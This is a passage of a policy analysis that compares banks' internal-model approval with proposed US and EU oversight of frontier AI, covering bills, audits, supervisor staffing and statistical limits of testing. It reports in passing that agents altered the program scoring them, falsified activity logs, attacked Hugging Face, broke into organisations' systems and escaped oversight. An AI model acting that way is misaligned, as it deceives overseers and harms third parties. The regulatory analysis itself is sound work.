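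A power to block AI models has some support in both chambers of Congress. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Overriding state laws may therefore be as great an obstacle to a bipartisan bill as the power to block models.

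Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### What Washington does now

The voluntary 30-day reviews described earlier began with an executive order that Trump signed in the first week of June 2026. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that industry and safety experts agreed the order was an important step, but that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

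The September accord added promises about companies' internal controls. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates after meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, an administration task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Stan, the White House published these on X:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
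| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check that it is keeping these promises |

An auditor hired at the last minute may have no minimum standards to audit against for another month, and those standards will be internal. In that respect, the accord's audit resembles the one Illinois will require from 2028, but a company can abandon the accord without breaking the law.

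There is little evidence that releases have had to wait for federal clearance. Hashim and colleagues liken the administration's approach to the MONITOR Act's licensing only in passing, and they don't name a model that had to wait. The order's terms are voluntary, which suggests that releases did not have to wait. The government has also kept its testing framework secret. If a company releases a model 30 days after submitting it, an outsider cannot tell whether officials cleared it, whether they raised objections that the company addressed, or whether the company waited out the period.

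A company may also find it hard to refuse an informal request to wait, because it wants government contracts or fears what officials could do under other laws. If developers wait for those reasons, the system has some of the effect of licensing but lacks its safeguards. A bank that applied for IRB could read the minimum requirements in advance, and the authorities in the EU had six months to try to agree on a decision. A licensing law could give AI developers similar protections, and so restrain officials as well as companies.

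### The case for standards set by government

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate, asking Congress to let the government, instead of AI companies, set binding standards for advanced AI. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, closer examination of models before internal or external deployment, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies, several AI safety groups, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which published the letter.

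The letter's signatories argued mainly that companies had lost the right to be trusted with their own rules. They cited the summer's incidents, in which models had escaped human oversight, and whistleblowers' accounts. They acknowledged that voluntary transparency had improved, but said that companies still controlled how far it went. They did not ask for licensing, and a law could meet their central demand by setting binding standards and punishing violations afterwards. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act fits the letter most clearly, while the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding federal standards that the signatories called a minimum.

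In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says Congress failed on social media when it left private companies to regulate themselves. He is drawn to the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only a law could make every company accept them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, an approach based partly on the oversight of large financial institutions. Federal agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, and publish it within six months. The scale would follow the way the government classifies nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens.

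That order of work makes sense because examiners need standards to apply. The comparison with nuclear material is less reassuring. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and know how much a bomb requires, but a model's ability to help with a weapon depends on who uses it, what other tools they have and how skilfully the tester prompts it. Six months may be enough to agree on a scale for measuring that ability, but not to learn how to rate models on it.

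Anthropic has proposed a more limited federal law. A company spokesperson said its draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (New Vision, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the leaked text is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing it could forestall a stronger law. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

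### The case against licensing

The most obvious drawback is delay. People who could have used the models for medicine or for defending computer systems would have to wait, even for the many models that turned out to be harmless. Supporters can answer that embedded evaluators could start work while a model was still in training and finish most of the review by the planned release date. This answer suits the SAFE AI Act better than a system in which a private organisation tests the model and an official then decides. It also depends on funding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal testing requirement, observes that such a requirement is binding only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

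Licensing can also protect companies that already have a licence from new competitors, because the largest developers can more easily pay for lawyers and testers and wait months for approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. A market leader that does so may want to limit competition as well as improve safety.

In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act argue that tying the rules to heavy spending on AI research and development leaves smaller innovators free to build. This protects a small company making an ordinary product, but it does less for the company most likely to challenge the leaders. That company must spend heavily to build a comparable model, so it comes under the rules just as it becomes a serious competitor.

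Political misuse is harder to guard against because, under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, would decide whether to block a release. An administration could favour a friendly company or hold back one whose chatbot criticised the administration, and call either decision a safety judgment. The ECB, which decides on the largest euro-area banks' models, is independent of governments by treaty.

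The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would confine examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. Such limits help only if a court can enforce them quickly, because a company that wins its case a year after officials blocked its model has lost most of the model's value. Published standards would help more, because a refusal that contradicted the test results would be easy to spot. Officials could abuse informal pressure in the same way under the present voluntary system, with less chance of anyone noticing.

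NetChoice, a technology industry group, also warned in the Washington Examiner that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk. An AI safety advocate replied in the same article that doing without outside verifiers was the greater risk. Bank supervisors have long read confidential customer and trading records, so the problem is manageable in principle. However, stolen model weights could do more damage than a leaked loan file, so evaluators would need stricter security.

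The objection that officials lack the expertise raises the hardest problem for all three bills. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. It proposes licensing private verifiers instead of having CAISI run the tests, because a new industry would attract the money and talent to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, which supports this approach, made a similar case in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

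If adequate tests do not exist, neither a private verifier nor a government official can certify a model as safe. Developers that can choose their verifier also have a reason to choose a lenient one, and catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private verification industry.

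A regulator could still use imperfect tests to refuse a model when they gave strong evidence that it was dangerous, as with the model that helped 12 of 20 volunteers, without claiming that every model it allowed was safe. That power would be closer to a veto than to a licence, and easier to justify with current tests. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would also have to approve models, and the public might take an approval as a stronger assurance than the tests could support.

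## Which approval safeguards could carry over to AI

The table sorts the regimes into the four grades of official involvement, from publication to permission before use. A regime that combines several grades appears under the highest.

| Grade | Regime | What officials can do about a weak model or framework |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | California's SB 53 | Sue a developer that fails to publish or breaks its own framework |
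| Publication | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, and write further reporting rules |
| Outside audit | Illinois's act, with audits from 2028 | Sue over breaches and read a redacted audit of compliance |
| Outside audit, by promise only | White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing in law |
| Supervisory review | Second pillar of Basel II | Require more capital |
| Supervisory review | US guidance on banks' other models (SR 26-2) | Inspect, and act against unsafe practices |
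| Supervisory review, voluntary | US 30-day reviews of AI models | Ask the developer to wait or make changes |
| Supervisory review | EU AI Act | Demand information, evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it |
| Supervisory review with a power to block | Revised FRONTIER Act (bill) | Block a dangerous model |
| Between review and permission | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Test against government standards before use, and block release |
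| Permission before use | Banks' credit and trading models for capital | Refuse, attach conditions or withdraw permission |
| Permission before use | MONITOR Act (bill) | Withhold approval |

The MONITOR Act is the only AI regime that would reach the grade that applied to banks' internal models. But the grades measure when officials get involved and what they may do, not whether they can tell a good model or framework from a bad one. Bank supervisors relied on eight safeguards to make that judgment, and an AI regulator could adopt some of them without requiring permission for every release.

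### What approval regulation assumes

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether a regulator could approve AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The power to require tests and the power to decide on approval strengthen each other. A drug company follows the regulator's rules for clinical trials because it needs the results to sell the drug. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since much of its future profit depends on drugs still awaiting approval. AI developers would be in a similar position because they release new models every few months.

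Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless found that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. Testing rules and restrictions would be hard to enforce, and AI lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with. They did not conclude that approval was impossible. From 1906 the United States could remove unsafe medicines from sale, but it began reviewing them before sale only in the 1930s, and the science of clinical trials developed alongside the law. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval for AI, but it also recommends that governments take several preparatory steps first.

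*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) argued that only the highest-risk activities justified licensing, and that licensing the frontier models of the time might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also warned that requiring a licence for release might not be enough, because someone could steal or leak a model before then. In 2026, agents running inside OpenAI's research environment attacked Hugging Face, which is another reason to doubt that a release licence would be enough.

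*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from Basel III to design an early-warning system for AI and identifies where the comparison with banking fails. A bank's accounts have to balance, which gives an auditor something to check, but a model's capabilities have no equivalent constraint. Those capabilities also change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. The paper acknowledges that ratios and buffers could make AI oversight look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Each of the eight safeguards also depends on conditions of this kind.

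### Standards set by the supervisor

Regulators required banks to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it's expected only once in a thousand years, because without a common standard each bank could have decided for itself how bad a year to cover. A government could likewise decide not to accept an AI model that enables a quarter of untrained people to complete a task close to making a biological weapon.

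That decision is useless until somebody specifies the test. In the earlier example, a developer treated its model as dangerous only if at least 18 of 20 volunteers succeeded. A model that would enable 80% of such people to succeed still has a 79% chance of passing that test by scoring below 18. If the regulator instead allowed no more than five successes, a model that enabled only half of such people to succeed would have about a 2% chance of passing. The regulator would also have to settle who counts as untrained, how long the volunteers get and what other tools they may use, because a developer could use any of these to lower the score.

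*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) separates the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should specify it, which debates about AI standards often merge. It recommends starting with broad principles under close official oversight and making the rules more specific as regulators learn. Basel II combined specific rules with broad principles from the start. It fixed the confidence level and the definition of default but required only that grades distinguish risk in a "meaningful" way. AI regulators have fewer parameters and definitions they could fix, so they would have to rely more on principles, which require more judgment from whoever applies them.

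The standards would also have to be public. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained to the Trump administration about opaque standards and unpredictable oversight in its reviews of frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Under a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle, which would give developers notice and keep the standards from going out of date unnoticed. With these changes, the safeguard could carry over to AI. It would also work without prior approval, since a court could enforce a published limit after release.

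### A track record before permission

Banks had to use a model for three years before approval because a model can fit past data very well and still fail as soon as it is put to use. A bad model did little harm during those years because it did not yet lower the bank's capital requirement.

A three-year trial would outlast the commercial lives of most AI models. It would also be dangerous, because an experimental model can attack other people's computers before anyone has approved it. A trial of a few weeks with a small number of users would reveal common faults but provide little evidence about rare ones.

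Because a developer lasts longer than its models, a regulator could look at whether the company's forecasts of its last few models' capabilities came true, how quickly it noticed incidents and whether its safeguards held up. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) has published a case for regulating frontier developers as entities, focusing more on their procedures and activities than on the properties of particular models. That approach would suit a rule based on a developer's track record. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that the law forbid training above a computing threshold unless the developer submits to supervision. The supervisor would then see the record as it formed instead of reconstructing it from an application.

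This version has two drawbacks. A good record with weaker models may be a poor guide to a much stronger one. New companies have no record at all, so they might have nothing to sell.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest a different way to use experience. They want developers to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. It would show whether a company was starting its next model with unanswered questions about the last, which is close to what a bank supervisor wanted to learn from three years of prior use.

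### The use test

The use test was meant to stop a bank from keeping one set of estimates for its supervisor and another for its lending. An AI version would require a developer to base its decisions on the same risk assessments it gives the regulator. If a developer's security staff restricted internal use of a model because it was so good at hacking, but the developer reported the model's hacking ability as low, the regulator would have reason to disbelieve the report.

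The test's financial incentive for honesty does not carry over to most catastrophic risks. A bank that underprices risky loans loses money, but a developer that underestimates how much its model helps people make weapons loses little by acting on that estimate. The incentive remains where the developer is the likely victim, for instance if the model sabotages the company's code or helps someone steal the model's weights.

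The remaining safeguard is to check whether a company's official risk report is consistent with its records of how it made decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe what these records might contain: who supplied the evidence, who challenged it beforehand, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The German loan data suggest that a regulator could learn a lot from this comparison, because the interest rates banks charged reflected risks that their regulatory estimates left out. But an AI regulator would have only internal documents to read, and employees may write less down if they expect an inspector to read it.

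### Independent validation

People who build a model tend to overlook its faults, and their managers may want them to. Banks therefore had to have models checked by staff who did not make the loans, and supervisors reviewed those checks. Independent checking has an obvious counterpart in AI, since developers already employ their own testers and invite some outsiders to test their models. It is also the safeguard the AI industry has gone furthest towards accepting.

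AI models are harder to test than banks' internal models. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that bank validation largely assumes a validated model will give stable, auditable outputs until the next review. A credit model returns the same probability of default each time it is given the same borrower, but an AI model may answer the same question differently each time. New instructions or tools can also change what an AI model does without any change to the model itself.

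AI models may also behave better in tests than in use, as Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in 2026 OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs, whereas no credit model has ever tampered with its backtest. Validators of AI models therefore need records that the model can't access, and they can't treat good behaviour in a test as proof of good behaviour in use.

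Even a well-run test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The banking model needs less adjustment on independence. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees and cited bank supervision as a template, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that working inside a company doesn't make an evaluator a supervisor. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement, and the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately act. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pool funded by all the developers. In the final phase of the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation,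 the government would assign one verifier to each type of risk, so no developer could choose a lenient one. Either arrangement would remove the conflict of interest that Illinois's audits leave in place.

### Permission for material changes

If a bank can freely change an approved model, the model it uses will soon differ from the one the supervisor approved. European rules therefore require a bank to get permission before changing a credit model in a way that lowers risk-weighted assets by a set percentage or more.

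A developer's framework is a document, so this safeguard could apply to it almost unchanged. The company that raised its danger threshold from 18 successes to 20 would have to ask for approval first. An official can spot such a change by comparing the two versions and can tell, without testing a model, whether it makes the framework stricter or looser.

Approval of changes to a model is harder to carry over. Carpenter and Ezell observe that further training, or the software built around a model, can alter its risks, so it is hard to say when it has become a new product that needs fresh approval. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the July FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in later substantial modifications towards its threshold. Computing is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to when a model needs fresh approval, because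 a developer can switch off a safety filter or connect a model to the internet without using any.

The European bank rule is a better pattern because it depends on the effect of a change. A developer could run a fixed set of tests before and after each update, and would need permission if the score for a dangerous ability rose by a set amount or if the safeguards failed more often. If only changes for the worse needed permission, a developer could tighten its safeguards without leaving a known weakness in place while it waited for approval.

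Developers may update a product every week, so the regulator would need a steady flow of data to see small changes adding up. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that large banks already send their supervisors some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. None of this works for a model that people can download, because anyone with a copy can retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer may never know.

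### Comparison with outcomes

Supervisors could be wrong about a bank's model at the start because they could later compare its forecasts with events.

Suppose a bank has 2,000 borrowers with a stated PD of 1%, so it expects 20 defaults a year. If the PD is right and defaults are independent, it will see 40 or more in only about one year in 20,000. Forty defaults would therefore be strong evidence of an error.

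Defaults cluster in bad years, which makes the test much weaker. If defaults are as closely linked as the IRB formula assumes for large companies, a bank whose true PD is 1% will see at least 40 defaults in roughly one year in seven. The supervisor would have to check whether other banks also had a bad year, or wait for more results. Bank supervisors can do both, and a badly wrong estimate is hard to hide after several years.

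AI catastrophes are presumably much rarer than defaults, and nobody would wait for several to correct an estimate. If every model-year, meaning one model in use for one year, carries the same independent chance p of a catastrophe, the chance of n model-years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest value of p that a clean record cannot rule out at 95% confidence.

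| Model-years without a catastrophe | Yearly chance per model that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten clean model-years are thus compatible with a yearly chance of catastrophe of almost 26%. If 30 frontier models were in use at any time, collecting the 299 model-years needed for a bound of 1% would take ten years, and by then developers would have replaced all the original models. Even a 1% chance would not be reassuring, because 30 models that each carried it would have a 26% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in any given year.

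The formula also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Models from one developer share training data and safeguards, so ten of them are not ten independent trials. A record built up by weaker models may also be irrelevant to a stronger one. Comparison with outcomes therefore does not carry over to AI at all for catastrophic harm itself.

### What could stand in for a catastrophe

Drug regulators often can't wait for the outcome they care about either, so they accept what Carpenter and Ezell call surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth in place of the patient's death. Researchers still argue about how well some of these surrogates work, but they can find out by following patients for years. An AI capability test is also a surrogate, but it can't be checked in this way. Nobody knows how much the danger of a biological attack rises when 12 volunteers succeed at a test instead of six,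 and there is no safe way to find out.

A regulator can get more data on capabilities by ordering more tests, which it can't do for catastrophes. If none of 20 volunteers succeeds, the formula above gives an upper limit of 14% on the true success rate. A trial with 299 volunteers would be expensive but possible, and if none succeeded, the limit would fall to 1%.

Safeguards are easier to test. Suppose a developer states that its filter lets through one in 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. Testers who make 10,000 such requests should expect ten to get through. If 25 do, the developer's figure is almost certainly wrong, since a true rate of one in 1,000 would let through 25 or more about one time in 20,000, the same odds as for the bank's 40 defaults. But real attackers look for requests that get through and share them, rather than choosing requests at random, so the filter could fail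 far more often in an attack than in the test.

The regulator could also check the developer's forecasts. Signatories of the EU code already have to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier. If a company's forecasts are repeatedly wrong, the regulator has reason to doubt its other judgments.

Incidents are evidence from real use, but the number reported depends on who looks for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the problem, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one incident for every 35,000 transcripts, and the company would have reported none without the search.

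A developer may report few incidents because its systems are safe or because it does not look carefully for incidents. Banks are less likely to overlook defaults, because missed payments show up in their accounts and regulators define what counts as default. An AI regulator could make developers' incident rates more comparable by requiring them all to scan their logs by the same method.

Near misses are more common than disasters, which makes them an attractive statistic, but they need a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. There is also no known ratio of near misses to catastrophes, so a regulator can't convert a count of near misses into a probability of catastrophe.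 Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a large number of interventions may indicate either alert supervision or weak controls earlier on.

A regulator could instead treat near misses as bank supervisors treated exceptions in the yellow zone. The developer would have to explain each one and accept tighter safeguards until it had fixed the cause. Near misses would then trigger action even though they don't measure the risk.

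### The missing fallback

Bank supervisors could credibly threaten to refuse a model because the bank could still lend under the standardised approach. In Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would block unsafe models and let safer ones through. It would have only those two options, so it would face heavy pressure to allow release whenever the evidence was mixed.

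US officials improvised a third outcome in mid-2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had since cleared a broad launch. So at least one frontier model has waited for federal clearance, although outsiders can't tell what OpenAI had to show officials in the meantime.

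A law could turn this kind of staged access into a standing rule. A developer could release any new model immediately under strict default safeguards. These might limit access to verified customers, keep the weights off the internet, bar the model from acting online without supervision, and require complete logs. The developer would need permission only to relax these safeguards, and would have to provide evidence that its model was safe with weaker ones. Under IRB, a bank could similarly use its own evidence to obtain a reduction from a cautious default.

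Default safeguards for AI would be weaker than the standardised risk weights they copy. A risk weight can be badly wrong for one loan, but the error is a limited sum of money and tends to average out over thousands of loans. Default safeguards have to work for each new model, including one whose abilities nobody has fully tested, and they are most likely to fail on the most capable models. They would also have to apply inside the company, or they would not cover dangerous experiments there.

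Allowing a limited launch during the review would ease the pressure for a quick decision only a little. If an open launch would bring in $300 million a month and a limited one $50 million, a four-month review would cost the developer $1 billion in delayed or lost sales, compared with $1.2 billion if it could sell nothing. By contrast, a bank that was refused permission for its model kept its customers.

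Floors like those on banks' PDs and total risk-weighted assets would be easier to apply to AI. A regulator could name a few safeguards, such as security for model weights, that developers must keep regardless of the evidence they present. As in banking, this would weaken the incentive to produce evidence. Risk experts in *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* warn that a bank's credit model may use up the whole saving that the 72.5% floor allows, leaving no commercial reason to maintain its other models. For AI, that drawback seems acceptable at first, because the evidence a developer could offer is still so limited.

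*Frontier AI lab misalignment risk* proposes copying Basel more literally by requiring developers to hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models act against people's intentions. Because the charge would vary with risk, regulators wouldn't have to choose between allowing a release and refusing it. But the formula needs a probability, and the table of model-years suggests there is little evidence to support one. Capital also can't undo a pandemic, though it can compensate the victims of a $1 billion cyberattack.

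### Conditions and withdrawal

Bank supervisors could attach conditions to an approval instead of refusing a flawed model. Conditional approval carries over well to AI models that run on the developer's own computers. A regulator could approve such a model for only some customers, require extra monitoring, or let the approval lapse after six months unless the developer renewed it. Wills describes a similar range of measures for AI supervisors, from informal guidance to delays, required changes and revoking a licence.

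Conditions on an approval need someone to enforce them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in the United States in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. If approvals lapsed by default, the company would bear the consequences of such delays.

Regulators can also leave their strongest powers unused. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and taken many lesser measures, but it never used its strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that milder measures work only if firms believe the regulator will go further. They propose that AI developers either test their procedure for stopping a model while outsiders watch or admit that they have never tried it.

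Companies and hospitals may have built their work around a popular AI model, so withdrawing it could be as disruptive as withdrawing a large bank's permission to use its internal model. The regulator could require developers to keep the previous version running as a substitute, much as banks that lose permission fall back on the standardised approach. A regulator cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, so it would have to treat permission to publish them as final and ask for much stronger evidence before giving it.

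## The staff, access and money an AI supervisor would need

In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone, but they didn't ask about the Chief Investment Office's growing portfolio until newspapers wrote about it. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models in August 2026. A few days earlier, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, and that unit has to cover every developer.

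A supervisor also needs steady funding, pay that can attract people from the developers, computers and secure rooms for testing, a legal right to see models and records, and enough time to decide. A shortage of any one of these can waste the others. For example, an expert without access can read only what the developer chose to publish, and a right of access achieves little if nobody has time to use it.

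### Current staff and budgets

The EU's 36 evaluators work alongside a second unit, which handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units at 71 people in the summer of 2026, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

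Other counts of the safety unit's staff are slightly higher, at about 40. Pisonero Hernández says most of the staff have technical backgrounds. However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article from September that found the office was still building the expertise it needed for enforcement.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, cannot compel developers to give it access, but it began with more money than the EU AI Office. It had £100 million, compared with the Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

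In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited reports that Chris Fall would be CAISI's new director. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that CAISI had no director as of 9 November and that the White House was drawing it closer. New York's office, DIGIT, announced its first full-time employee in September.

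For comparison, the ECB's model review used nearly 100 ECB and national supervisors, plus consultants, to cover 65 banks. The AI bodies have fewer companies to watch, but the systems they evaluate change much faster. AI evaluators also lack the decades of rules and case files that bank examiners can start from, and often have to invent a test before they can run it.

### Pay and hiring

Anyone who can find the faults in a frontier model could probably earn far more building one than working for an AI supervisor. The top salary on the US government's general pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that.

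Congress addressed a smaller pay gap in banking by letting the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set their own pay scales and fund themselves through charges to banks instead of annual appropriations. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would probably need a similar arrangement. It still couldn't match the shares that AI developers grant their staff, so it would have to rely partly on people who want to do this work for its own sake.

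Slow hiring is an obstacle, along with money. The EU AI Office attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute, but the publication Transformer found in 2025 that it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, to that post, but many frontier models were released and superseded between the application deadline and his appointment.

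### Access, computers and secure rooms

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on developers agreeing to give it access. The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CAISI and the UK institute still depend on developers' consent for access.

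An AI supervisor would need access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. An evaluator can learn about these procedures only from internal records and conversations with staff. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the ECB's inspectors learned much the same from banks' records.

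The more a supervisor can see, the more damage a thief could do by breaking in. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information.

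A supervisor with files on six developers' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target. It could instead test the models on the developers' computers, but then the developer might watch the tests or control what the tester sees. An EU rule lets officials have logging switched off, which deals with part of this problem. A supervisor would also need its own computing power, at least to analyse results and test downloadable models.

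### How many reviewers

Suppose six developers each release four models a year that need review, and eight reviewers spend six weeks on each model. That makes 24 reviews of 48 person-weeks each, or 1,152 person-weeks a year. If a reviewer works 44 weeks a year, the supervisor needs about 26 full-time reviewers.

A busy developer probably makes more than four releases a year. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR evaluations of four OpenAI releases from 2025: GPT-4.5, o3 with o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR doesn't evaluate everything that OpenAI releases.

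The time allowed for each review also looks short. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, which is about 28 person-weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. That is about 104 person-weeks if they work full-time.

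Each of these projects covers one kind of question at one company. A review under the EU code must cover four risks, so 48 person-weeks would leave only 12 for each. First attempts take longer than routine work, and later reviews could reuse the same tests, so the Apollo figure is probably a high estimate.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
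| None | 1,152 | 26 |
| Six releases per developer instead of four | 1,728 | 39 |
| Twelve releases per developer | 3,456 | 79 |
| One internal model reviewed for every model released | 2,304 | 52 |
| 15 developers, the most that the drafters of the EU code expected | 2,880 | 65 |
| 28 person-weeks for each of four risks, as at METR | 2,688 | 61 |
| 104 person-weeks for each of four risks, as at Apollo | 9,984 | 227 |

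The EU's 36 evaluators would be enough to meet the starting estimate, but none of the others. The table counts only reviewers. The AI Office's compliance unit has about as many people as its evaluation unit, and at that ratio a supervisor with 26 reviewers would need about 50 staff in total.

Reviewing companies instead of releases would save a lot of this work. If a supervisor studied each of the six developers once a year, at Apollo's level of effort for all four risks, and spent 12 person-weeks checking each new release for important changes, it would need about 63 reviewers instead of 227. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar exercise, in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month with access to their most capable internal models. However, a light check may miss a sudden jump in ability, so the supervisor would need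 a rule for when a release gets the full review.

AI tools could reduce all these numbers. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. But a supervisor that relies on a developer's model to examine that developer would have to check that the model's mistakes don't favour its maker.

### When the deadlines come together

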